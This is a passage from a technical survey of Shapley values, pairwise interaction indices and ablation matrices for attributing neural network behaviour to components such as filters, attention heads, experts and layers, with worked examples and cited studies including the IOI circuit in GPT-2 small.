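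*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) argues for linearity in the case of network components. A network's accuracy is an average over test examples, so it is natural to want a neuron's value for the whole test set to be the average of its values for the individual examples. The paper's example is hospitals that cannot share patient data but can each compute the values locally and then combine them. This is a good reason to want linearity across prompts or examples. The usual uniqueness proof needs a stronger assumption, that linearity holds for all value functions, including unanimity games that may not resemble anything a trained network does.

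Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values treat interactions. If a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average 0, every input gets exactly 1/d of the output, however large or small its own value, which they consider uninformative. This seems less troubling for ablation, where a component is either on or off. If a task fails unless ten heads are all working, nothing in the scores justifies an unequal split. But the Shapley values can't distinguish this case from one where each of the ten heads adds a tenth of the score on its own.

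The values also depend on what counts as a player. Kumar and colleagues add an input that always equals an existing one, and the values of the other inputs change, even though the model's output is the same on all realistic data. The same problem arises with components. If an experimenter treats head C as two parts and both are necessary, each part gets 5/12. C's total then rises from 2/3 to 5/6, while A and B fall to 1/12 each, even though the network has not changed.

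An alternative to assigning numbers is to list sets of components that are enough to produce the behaviour. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of input features whose values guarantee the model's prediction. The number of subsets tested to find one such set is proportional to the number of features, whereas exact Shapley values require testing every subset. In the three-head example, the equivalent sets would be {A, C} and {B, C}, which show that C is necessary and that A and B are interchangeable. This approach works best for behaviour that either happens or does not, and a logit difference that falls gradually would need a cut-off.

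### Components are not like inputs

Ablating a component of a deep network changes what later components receive, whereas masking one input leaves the values of the other inputs unchanged. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, write a model as a series of nested functions, in which each layer works on the output of the one before. When an earlier component C is off, A still runs but receives different input, so what A does when it is "working" depends on whether C is on.

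The mathematics is unaffected, because every set of working components still has a score and the axioms still determine one rule. But a marginal contribution now includes the response of every later component, so a component can have a high Shapley value without writing any part of the answer, as C does.

Treating the neurons of a single layer as inputs to the rest of the network could avoid this. Neurons in the same layer of an MLP do not feed one another, so switching one off leaves the others' activations unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou reject this approach because it leaves out interactions between neurons in different layers, which they want the values to include.

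Averaging over every set also means including heavily ablated networks, and it is unclear how much these reveal about the intact one. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that has inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ = x₁x₂. Replacing x₃ independently of the other two creates combinations that never occur in the data, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates. Ablating half of a language model's heads raises a comparable concern. Heavily ablated networks may affect the Shapley values less than their weights suggest, because a network with very few working components usually scores at chance whether or not one more is restored. Ghorbani and Zou use this to save computation by treating marginal contributions as zero once performance has collapsed.

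Unlike with most sets of inputs, the experimenter knows the order in which a deep network's components run. The asymmetric Shapley values proposed by Frye, Feige and Rowat can use this order. They drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders consistent with causal knowledge, such as those that place causes before their effects. In the three-head example, C would always come before A and B. C alone never raises the score, so its value would be 0 even though both routes depend on it, and A and B would get 1/2 each. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior assumptions a significant limitation, and the example supports them.

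### Filters, heads and experts

Most later work on components stems from Ghorbani and Zou's paper. They studied Inception-v3, an image classifier, and treated each of its 17,216 filters as a player. A filter responds to one pattern across the whole image and corresponds roughly to a neuron. To ablate a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of validation images, without retraining the network. The score was accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They estimated the Shapley values by sampling orders of the filters.

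Most values were close to zero. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Filters with high values for a single category mattered mainly for that category. For "carousel", removing the top 20 reduced accuracy on that category to 8%, compared with 40% for filters chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method. The researchers also report that Shapley values were more effective than single ablations for finding filters critical to a single category. This would be expected if some filters compensate for one another's removal, because single ablations would miss them. However, the 8% figure does not establish such interactions without the losses from removing each of the 20 filters separately for comparison.

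Shapley values can also identify harmful filters. A smaller network that classified faces by gender correctly classified only 54.7% of the black women in a balanced test set. After Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on that set, the figure rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy across the four groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. They also ranked Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped an attacker who adds imperceptible changes to images. Removing the top 16 cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack.

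Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied Shapley values to attention heads to test whether some heads in a multilingual model serve particular languages and add noise when the model processes others. They trained XLM-R, a transformer with 144 heads, on tasks in English and tested it in other languages. Each head had a switch that set its output to zero, and the score was accuracy on 512 examples. They then removed every head whose Shapley value was negative with high confidence.

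On XNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, this meant removing 4 to 9 heads per language. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in 12. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy in 14 of the 15. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for every other language, which fits the hypothesis.

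The results for part-of-speech tagging were more uneven. In 7 of 13 languages, the method found no heads to remove. The paper's headline relative gain of 24.7% comes from Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads raised accuracy to 55.3%, so about two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right heads.

Held and Yang's values are not quite Shapley values, because they sampled only states in which at least half the heads were working. They wanted to measure what heads do when most of the network is present. In the three-head example, allowing at most one head to be missing reduces the average to the single effects 0, 0 and 1. Restricting sampling to more nearly intact networks brings the results closer to ordinary ablation and misses more of the backups that matter only after several other heads are lost.

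Neuroscientists similarly infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. Damage to one region can be misleading if another region takes over, so it helps to study combinations of lesions. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) apply this approach, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, to artificial networks in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* They disable many combinations of units and estimate each unit's Shapley value from the results. Since the Shapley value is linear, they can also compute a separate value for every element of an output. For a face-generating network with 1,987 filters, this produced a map of each filter's contribution to every pixel.

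In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the distribution of Shapley values across hidden neurons depended on whether training penalised large weights. With the penalty, removing the top 40 of 200 hidden neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%.

The largest model they studied was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer together made little difference. The model scored about 65% on the GSM8K maths problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic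 lowered that score by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-contributing expert.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that the model contains redundant experts, but the evidence for this is weak. If the seven experts in the first layer could all do the same important job, removing any one of them would be harmless, but removing all seven would hurt performance unless the remaining expert could also do that job. A simpler explanation is that the seven experts contribute little to these tasks. Low values and small joint effects are consistent with components that do not matter, and showing redundancy would require a positive ablation excess.

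### The parts of a head, and whole layers

With few enough players, there is no need to sample. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single attention head into three. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the current and earlier positions to decide where to attend, and then copies information in the form of value vectors. Saurez and colleagues treat the query, the keys and the values as players. A player that is "on" uses activations from the original prompt, and one that is "off" uses activations from a contrasting prompt. Three players have only eight combinations, so the Shapley value is exact. For the query it is

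φ(Q) = 1/3 [S(Q) − S(∅)] + 1/6 [S(QK) − S(K)] + 1/6 [S(QV) − S(V)] + 1/3 [S(QKV) − S(KV)]

Here S measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the query had the largest share in name movers, and the keys had the largest share in S-inhibition heads. The result for name movers fits the account by Wang and colleagues, in which S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend from the end of the prompt, the position that supplies the query. But the split doesn't show how the query and key interact, which they almost certainly do because attention depends on their product, so neither may be able to redirect it alone. If a head's output changed only when both came from the original prompt, each would get half the credit, the same as if they had contributed equally and independently. The score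 also covers only the head's direct output, and a head can matter mainly by influencing later heads. Saurez and colleagues therefore use the three shares as weights in a further calculation that traces importance back through the network.

A large language model has fewer layers than heads or neurons, but still too many for exact Shapley values. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses transformer layers as players, gives the number of evaluations needed for 32 layers as 32 × 2^32, or about 137 billion. Zhang and colleagues treated each attention layer and each MLP or expert layer as a separate player in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and used accuracy on six sets of questions as the score. They ablated a layer by skipping it, so the residual stream passed through unchanged.

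The three layers with the highest Shapley values accounted for 29% of the total in the 8B model, 37% in the 70B model and 37.5% in Mixtral. All of them were near the input. In the 8B model, they were the first attention layer and the first two MLPs. Ablating one of these "cornerstone" layers often reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, while ablating any other layer usually had only a small effect.

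Zhang and colleagues removed at most four layers at a time, and only consecutive ones. They say this inflates the values but keeps the ranking accurate. The ranking may not be accurate if distant layers compensate for each other, because the experiment never removed such layers together. The agreement between their values and single ablations is also less impressive than it looks, since both come from nearly intact models.

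Single ablations alone can show that layers interact. If ablating any one of three layers reduces a model to guessing, each layer's effect equals the model's entire score above chance, and the three effects add up to three times that amount. Ablating all three together cannot lower the score much further than ablating one, so the layers must depend on one another or on something they share. Their Shapley values show only that each layer gets a large share of the total effect, because the values have to add up to that total.

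## Interaction indices: Shapley, Shapley-Taylor, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap

Interaction indices are a compromise between Shapley values, which don't identify the components that interact, and the full list of Harsanyi dividends, which has a term for every possible group. They assign one number to each pair of components, or to each group up to a chosen size. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, so a pairwise index has that many interaction terms.

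Each index scores a pair by averaging its discrete derivative over the possible sets T of other working components. In the three-head example, each pair leaves only one other head, so there are two derivatives to average. For A and C, and for B and C, the derivative is 1 with the third head off and 0 with it on. For A and B, it is 0 with the third head off and −1 with it on. The indices differ in the weight they give each of these two states.

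### Three shared axioms

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, build on three axioms familiar from the Shapley value: linearity, symmetry and dummy. The dummy axiom now also requires that a component with a fixed contribution has no interaction with anything else. Every index that satisfies all three has the form

I(S) = Σ over T⊆N\S of w(t) × δ_S v(T)

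where δ_S v(T) is the discrete derivative of the group S when T is also working, and t is the number of components in T. For groups S of a given size, the weight w depends only on t. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, use the term "cardinal interaction index" for anything of this form.

For single components, adding the efficiency axiom leaves the Shapley value as the only choice. For pairs and larger groups, many indices satisfy all four axioms, so each proposal needs a further requirement. Fumagalli and colleagues describe the right extension of the Shapley value to interactions as an open question. The four indices below are the best known, but there are others, such as the one Marichal and Roubens propose in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*.

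### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index of a pair is

I(ij) = Σ over T⊆N\ij of [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × δ_ij v(T)

The recursive axiom singles out the Shapley interaction index. For a pair of components i and j, it requires their interaction to equal i's value in a network where j is always on, minus i's value in a network where j is always off. The values for single components must be Shapley values.

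In the example, when C is always on, either A or B is enough to produce the full score, so they split it equally and A's Shapley value is 1/2. When C is always off, A's value is 0, so the interaction of A and C is 1/2. A adds nothing when B is always on, but its value is 1/2 when B is always off, because A and C are then both necessary. The interaction of A and B is therefore −1/2. Researchers can interpret the index as the change in one head's Shapley value when the other head is always on instead of always off.

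Critics of the recursive axiom say that it is technical and that its main purpose is to make the answer unique. Gevaert and Saeys prefer to replace it with an axiom about partnerships, which are groups whose members have no effect unless all of them are working. Their axiom requires the interaction within a partnership to equal the value of the partnership treated as a single component. This version seems more natural and leads to the same index.

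Merging partners also explains how the Shapley interaction index divides dividends among pairs. If a task needs all g components of a group, any two of them form a partnership. Merging the two leaves g − 1 components, all of them necessary, so the merged component has a Shapley value of 1/(g − 1). The index therefore gives each pair 1/(g − 1) of the dividend of every group of g components that contains it.

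The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set T the same weight:

I(ij) = [1 / 2^(n−2)] × Σ over T⊆N\ij of δ_ij v(T)

This is the same average over on-off states as in the last column of the earlier table of dividends. A pair gets 1/2^(g−2) of the dividend of a group of g components that contains it, because the other g − 2 members are all on in that fraction of the states.

The Banzhaf index also satisfies the recursive axiom, but its terms for single components are Banzhaf values, which replace efficiency with a rule about merging. When two components are treated as one, the merged component's value must equal the sum of their separate values. In the example, the Banzhaf values of A and C are 1/4 and 3/4. Together, A and C produce the answer with or without B, so the merged component's value is 1, as required. Its Shapley value is also 1, but the separate Shapley values of A and C add up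 to only 5/6. However, the Banzhaf values of all three components add up to 5/4, which exceeds the score of 1 to be explained.

### Shapley-Taylor: terms that add up

The single terms of the Shapley interaction index are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the whole score, and the pair terms are added on top. Gevaert and Saeys point out that this makes sense in game theory, where the payoff goes to individual players and the interactions only provide extra information. But someone who wants to divide a model's behaviour into the effects of single parts and combinations will want all the terms together to add up to the whole score.

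Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, therefore drop the recursive axiom and apply efficiency to the full list of terms, up to a maximum order k that the user chooses. To get a unique index, they add the interaction distribution axiom, which gives the whole dividend of any group with more than k members to terms for groups of exactly k members.

With k = 2, a component's single term is v(i) − v(∅), its effect when nothing else is working. The pair term is

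I(ij) = (2/n) × Σ over T⊆N\ij of δ_ij v(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. An equivalent recipe is to switch the components on in a random order and take the derivative at the moment just before the first member of the pair comes on. In the three-head example, B comes before both A and C in two of the six orders. The state with B off therefore has a weight of 2/3, and the state with B on has a weight of 1/3. This gives A and C an interaction of 2/3, and the same weights give A and B an interaction of −1/3.

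Each of the g(g − 1)/2 pairs in a group of g gets an equal share of that group's dividend, so no dividend is counted twice. But the pair terms depend on the maximum order k that the user chooses. With k = 3, the terms for the example equal its dividends, and the interaction of A and C rises from 2/3 to 1. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices don't depend on k.

### Faith-Shap: the best fit with pairs

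*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) starts from the fact that the Shapley values also solve a regression problem. The problem is to assign each component one number so that, for every set S of working components, the numbers in S add up as nearly as possible to the score v(S). The Shapley values are the best fit when the sets are suitably weighted and the fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set.

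Faith-Shap adds terms for pairs, or for groups up to a maximum order ℓ. It minimises

Σ over S of μ(S) × [v(S) − Σ over R⊆S with |R| ≤ ℓ of E(R)]²

where E(R) is the term for the group R. For a set of s components, the weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]. The fit must again be exact at both ends, which guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among all indices that come from a weighted regression of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

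For ℓ = 2, the pair terms are again weighted averages of discrete derivatives:

E(ij) = Σ over T⊆N\ij of [6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)!] × δ_ij v(T)

Each pair in a group of g components gets 6/(g(g + 1)) of the group's dividend, and each single member gets −2(g − 2)/(g(g + 1)). In groups of three or more, the pairs' shares add up to more than the whole dividend, and the members' negative shares bring the total back to the dividend. With ten components that are all necessary for a score of 1, the pair terms add up to about 2.45 and the single terms to about −1.45.

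In the three-head example, Faith-Shap gives each head a single term of 1/6, the pair A and B a term of −1/2, and each of the other two pairs a term of 1/2. The fit predicts 5/6 when A and C are working, where the true score is 1, and −1/6 when A and B are working, where the true score is 0. It predicts 1/6 for any head on its own, where the true score is also 0. The fit is exact when no heads or all three are working, and off by 1/6 in each of the other six states. The Shapley-Taylor terms are exact for single heads but off by 1/3 for every pair, so their total squared error is twice as large.

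| Index (order 2 where it matters) | A and C | B and C | A and B | Single terms for A, B, C | Sum of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 7/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1 |

All four indices agree on the sign of every pair term. Three also agree on the size, but only because the network is small. In a group of ten components, each pair's share of the dividend is 1/9 for Shapley, 3/55 for Faith-Shap, 1/45 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/256 for Banzhaf.

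Tsai and colleagues also define a Faith-Banzhaf index, which weights all sets equally in the regression and doesn't require an exact fit for the empty and full sets. Its highest-order terms equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index. In the example, its fit is off by 1/8 in all eight states, including the intact network.

### A product and a majority vote

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two examples to argue for the Shapley-Taylor index. In the first, each of three components adds 1 to the score on its own, and there is a bonus of c when all three are working. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 1 to each component and c/3 to each pair, which they think anyone would expect. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, or 3c/2 in total, so it inflates the interaction by half. The second example shows that the inflation grows with the size of the group. If the score is 1 only when all n components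 are working, the pair terms add up to n/2 under the Shapley interaction index and to 1 under Shapley-Taylor.

They also consider forcing the Shapley interaction terms to add up by subtracting half of each component's pair terms from its Shapley value. In the bonus case, this leaves 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6 for each component. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but those terms would not add up to the total.) A large enough bonus makes each component's individual term negative, even though each component is worth 1 by itself.

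However, c/2 has a reasonable interpretation. For the bonus alone, any two components form a partnership, and as a unit they are credited with half of c because the third component is equally necessary. The Shapley interaction index measures what the pair is worth as a unit, while the Shapley-Taylor index divides c among the three pairs. Order-2 Faith-Shap satisfies efficiency and gives the same terms here as the adjusted Shapley index, c/2 for each pair and 1 − c/6 for each component. So c/2 is not simply a result of giving up efficiency, and any objection to these values also applies to Faith-Shap.

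A majority vote of three components is a harder case. The score is 1 if at least two components work and 0 otherwise. Each Shapley-Taylor pair term is 1/3 and the single terms are 0, so the whole score counts as interaction. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair and −2 for all three components together. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the 0 plainly wrong for a function that depends on pairs. They also find that as the number of components increases, the sum of all the Shapley interaction terms grows without limit in magnitude and alternates in sign, although the score being explained is always 1.

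The Shapley interaction index is 0 because it gives equal weight to two discrete derivatives that cancel. A pair's derivative is +1 when the third component is off, because both members of the pair are then required, and −1 when it is on, because they are then redundant. The Shapley-Taylor index weights these derivatives by 2/3 and 1/3, which leaves 1/3. Faith-Shap, like the Shapley interaction index, gives 0 for every pair, and it assigns 1/3 to each component, as if the vote were additive. An experimenter who ablates pairs from the intact network would find an excess of +1, which indicates redundancy.

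None of these numbers is a good description of a pair whose interaction reverses. A reader would take 1/3 to mean mild cooperation, which occurs in neither state, and 0 to mean no interaction. The two derivatives are more informative than any average of them.

### Objections to Shapley-Taylor

Tsai and colleagues argue that the interaction distribution axiom assigns too much to the highest-order terms. The lower-order terms depend only on what happens when everything else is off, so the highest-order terms must make up the rest of the total. In their example, a task has 11 available workers. One worker alone achieves nothing, and a group of s workers, with s at least 2, achieves s − p × s(s − 1)/2, because the two workers in any pair interfere with each other with probability p. Tsai and colleagues think a sensible explanation would credit each worker with about 1 and each pair with about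 −p.

| Index (order 2) | Single term, p = 0.1 | Pair term, p = 0.1 | Single term, p = 0.2 | Pair term, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |

With p = 0.1, the Shapley-Taylor index assigns positive interactions to pairs, even though every extra pair reduces what the group achieves. With p = 0.2, all 11 workers together achieve exactly 0 and the single terms are 0, so every pair term must also be 0. The index then contains no information about the groups larger than one worker and smaller than all 11, most of which achieve something.

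The wrong sign comes from very small groups. When at least two other workers are present, the derivative of a pair is −p. With one other worker present, it is −1 − p. With no others present, it is 2 − p, because the two workers can start a task that neither could start alone. The Shapley-Taylor index puts 18% of its weight on this last case, which is enough to outweigh the negative cases when p = 0.1.

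A second example has the opposite pattern. Each wind turbine costs less as more members of a family build them, except that a single member builds one for free. Cooperation should count as positive here, but only Faith-Shap and Banzhaf have positive pair terms, at 0.07 and 0.09. The pair terms are −0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.12 for Shapley.

Both examples behave oddly at a group size of one, where the Shapley-Taylor index gets its single terms, so they are not a neutral test. Although Faith-Shap fits better overall, it predicts a payoff of 0.95 for a worker on their own, when the true payoff is 0. But a network with almost everything ablated may well behave oddly too, so the objection is more relevant to ablation than to many other uses of these indices.

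### How much each state counts

We can make this comparison precise by calculating the total weight that each index gives to states with exactly t other components working. There are C(n − 2, t) such states for a given pair, so the total is that number times the weight of one state. For the Shapley interaction index,

C(n − 2, t) × t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! = (n − 2)! / (n − 1)! = 1/(n − 1)

Every t from 0 to n − 2 therefore has the same total weight. For the pairwise Shapley-Taylor index,

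C(n − 2, t) × (2/n) / C(n − 1, t) = 2(n − 1 − t) / (n(n − 1))

which falls steadily as more components are working. The same calculation for the other two indices gives the remaining rows of the table, with percentages for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

| Index | Total weight on t others working | No other head working | All 142 others working | At least three-quarters of the others working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
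| Shapley | 1/(n − 1) | 0.70% | 0.70% | 25% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(n − 1 − t) / (n(n − 1)) | 1.39% | 0.01% | 6.5% |
| Faith-Shap | 6(t + 1)(n − 1 − t) / ((n − 1)n(n + 1)) | 0.03% | 0.03% | 16% |
| Banzhaf | C(n − 2, t) / 2^(n−2) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The ablation excess of a pair, measured in the intact model, thus has a weight of about 0.7% in the Shapley interaction index, about 0.01% in the Shapley-Taylor index and 1/2^142 in the Banzhaf index. About 95% of the Banzhaf weight is on states with between 60 and 82 of the other heads working.

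We can also compare the indices by supposing that each of the other components is on with probability x. The Banzhaf index fixes x at 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages equally over all values of x from 0 to 1. The Shapley-Taylor index weights each value by 2(1 − x), and Faith-Shap by 6x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. The Shapley-Taylor index gets the second part of its name from a result by Dhamdhere and colleagues, who show that it is a Taylor series for the expected score as x goes from 0 to 1. The lower-order terms are derivatives at x = 0, where everything is off, and the highest-order terms are the remainder.

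### When the rest of the network has stopped working

These weights would matter less if two components interacted in much the same way regardless of which other components were active. This is unlikely in a language model, which can stop functioning altogether when enough components are ablated.

Suppose two heads out of 144 are exact duplicates, and the network scores 1 if at least one of them and at least three-quarters of the other heads are working, and 0 otherwise. In the intact model, ablating either duplicate alone has no effect and ablating both destroys the behaviour, so the excess is +1, the maximum. The discrete derivative is −1 in every state where the rest of the network functions and 0 in all the others. The indices are therefore the values in the last column of the table with a minus sign: −0.25 for Shapley, −0.16 for Faith-Shap, −0.065 for Shapley-Taylor and practically 0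 for Banzhaf. The heads are equally redundant whichever index we use, and most of the difference between −1 and these values comes from states in which there was no behaviour left to measure.

A failing network can also change the sign of an index, as happened with the 11 workers. Near the point where the network starts to function, any two components that help it get there will look complementary, even if they do unrelated things or duplicate each other once the network is running. A positive Shapley-Taylor term for two heads might therefore mean only that a nearly empty network needs more heads to function.

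States other than the intact model are also worth measuring. If three heads duplicate one another, the excess of any two is 0 in the intact model because the third takes over, and their redundancy appears only once the third is off. An average over other states can detect this redundancy, but the standard indices include states much further from the intact model than are needed to do so.

An index satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy with any weights that depend only on t, so it could use only states with, say, at least 90% of the components working. Held and Yang did something similar for the values of single heads, leaving at least half of the heads on. An index restricted this way would generally lose efficiency, so its terms would no longer be guaranteed to add up to the score. That seems a small loss if the aim is to find which components depend on each other rather than to divide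 up credit.

Applying Shapley-Taylor to the damage Δ(U) instead of the score v(S) keeps efficiency and stays closer to the intact model. The single terms are then the ordinary single-ablation effects, and the weights on the pair derivatives are reversed, with the most weight on the intact model (1.4% for 144 heads). In the three-head example, the single terms become 0, 0 and 1, and the pair terms become +2/3 for A and B and −1/3 for each of the other pairs. A positive pair term now means redundancy. For the other three indices, this switch only changes the sign of the pair terms, because those indices weight t and n − 2 − t equally.

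### Mostly a tool for inputs

So far, researchers have mainly applied these indices to model inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied word pairs in film reviews and found, for example, a large positive interaction for the negation in "won't be disappointed". Tsai and colleagues found the same for "never forgot", where each word on its own made a review look negative. Studies of attention heads have more often computed values for single heads, as Fekete and Bjerva (2025) do in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*.

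*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measured pairwise Shapley-Taylor interactions between the inputs of language and speech models. In models that predict the next word, pairs of words interacted more when they were close in the grammatical structure of the sentence. Words within idioms also interacted non-linearly, both in these models and in masked models, which fill in hidden words. In speech models, interactions were stronger where a consonant was likely to affect the sound of a neighbouring vowel. The grammatical result needs some caution because an earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), found a strong correlation with grammatical distance in the masked model but not in the next-word model.

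The formula in that earlier version is also much simpler than the name of the index suggests. It takes the output for the intact input, subtracts the outputs with each word ablated separately, adds the output with both ablated, and divides the length of the resulting vector by the length of the original output. It does not average over the states of the other words, so the result is the size of one discrete derivative, measured with everything else present. Taking the length also removes the sign that would distinguish redundancy from cooperation. Apart from the lost sign and the rescaling, this is the same measurement as the ablation excess of a pair.

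## Pairwise ablation matrices and what they have shown

Computing the ablation excess of two components takes only four scores, all from a network with at most two components missing. Researchers who want to know which components depend on each other in the working model can therefore measure the excess directly, without averaging over heavily ablated states. Measuring it for every pair gives a pairwise ablation matrix, a table with one row and one column per component.

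### Measuring the matrix

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the score and the baseline, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Run the intact model on every prompt and record the score.
3. Ablate each component alone and run the same prompts again.
4. Ablate each pair together and run the same prompts again.
5. For each prompt, compute E(i,j) = v(N\i) + v(N\j) − v(N) − v(N\ij), which is the earlier definition written out in scores.
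6. Average E(i,j) over the prompts and attach an interval to the average.

The matrix is symmetric, because E(i,j) equals E(j,i), and its diagonal can hold the effects of ablating each component alone. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, each off-diagonal entry is also the change in one component's effect when the other has already been ablated. An excess of +0.26 means that the effect of ablating i is 0.26 larger after j has been ablated than before, and vice versa.

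The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs, so a full matrix takes 10,441 runs per prompt, including the intact model and the single ablations, or about 10.4 million runs for 1,000 prompts. A full matrix for neurons is infeasible. Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, has 350,208 MLP neurons and therefore about 61 billion pairs. The studies below all measured selected parts of the matrix.

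Step 5 doesn't change the average, but it does affect the interval. An easy prompt tends to raise all four scores, and subtracting within each prompt cancels this shared variation. If each run used different prompts, the variation would not cancel, and the noise in the excess would be about twice the noise in a single score.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use 1,000 prompts and report the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by √1000. This interval describes the mean, and the spread across prompts can be much wider. For the backup head 11.2 and the three name movers, they report an excess of 0.596 ± 0.044, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 across prompts. That is larger than the mean, so the excess was probably near zero or negative on many prompts.

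The formula also treats the prompts as independent. Prompts built from one sentence template resemble each other, so even a thousand of them provide little evidence about other templates. Erramilli therefore uses a bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data, and resamples both the templates and the names. But that study has only four templates, so its intervals cannot reflect much variety in wording.

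Large matrices also produce false positives. If no two heads in GPT-2 small interacted, about 515 of the 10,296 pairwise 95% intervals would exclude zero. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% requires intervals about 2.3 times as wide. A less strict rule limits the expected share of false positives among the reported pairs. Under either rule, the largest entry in a noisy matrix is probably an overestimate, so researchers should measure it again on fresh prompts. With many prompts, even trivial excesses become statistically significant. For example, one of the head pairs below has an excess of only −0.004, but its interval excludes zero.

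### Grouping heads into blocks

Treating each of the IOI circuit's seven groups of heads as a single component reduces the matrix from 325 pairs, for 26 heads, to 21. The excess of two groups has the same form as that of two components, but it sums the interaction terms of every set of heads that includes at least one from each group, not just the pairs. For groups of three and eight heads, there are 7 × 255 = 1,785 such sets, of which only 24 are pairs. Two groups can therefore have a large excess even if every pair of heads between them has an excess of zero.

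The coarsest pairwise ablation matrix has two blocks, the circuit and everything else. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, an excess of −2.52 over the sum of the two separate effects. The 118 heads help while the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated, so removing them then raises the logit difference by 1.08.

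### Name movers, backups and negative name movers

Erramilli measured the excess between three groups of heads in the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers. The prompts combined 128 pairs of names with four sentence templates, each in two name orders. Erramilli repeated every measurement with two baselines, zero and the head's average output on ordinary prompts from the same template.

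On the original template with mean ablation, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. If the effects were additive, removing both groups would lower it by 0.813. Removing both actually lowered it by 1.869, about 1.06 more than that. The backups look fairly unimportant while the name movers are working but become much more important without them.

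The excess between the name movers and the negative name movers is even larger. The table gives averages over all eight combinations of template and name order.

| Groups | Excess, mean ablation | Excess, zero ablation | Pairs of heads | Excess per pair (mean, zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 | 24 | 0.045, 0.053 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 | 6 | 0.305, 0.280 |
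| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 | 16 | 0.031, 0.032 |

The order was the same in every combination under both baselines. The gap between the top two was 0.75 (interval 0.56 to 0.93) under mean ablation and 0.41 (interval 0.21 to 0.61) under zero ablation.

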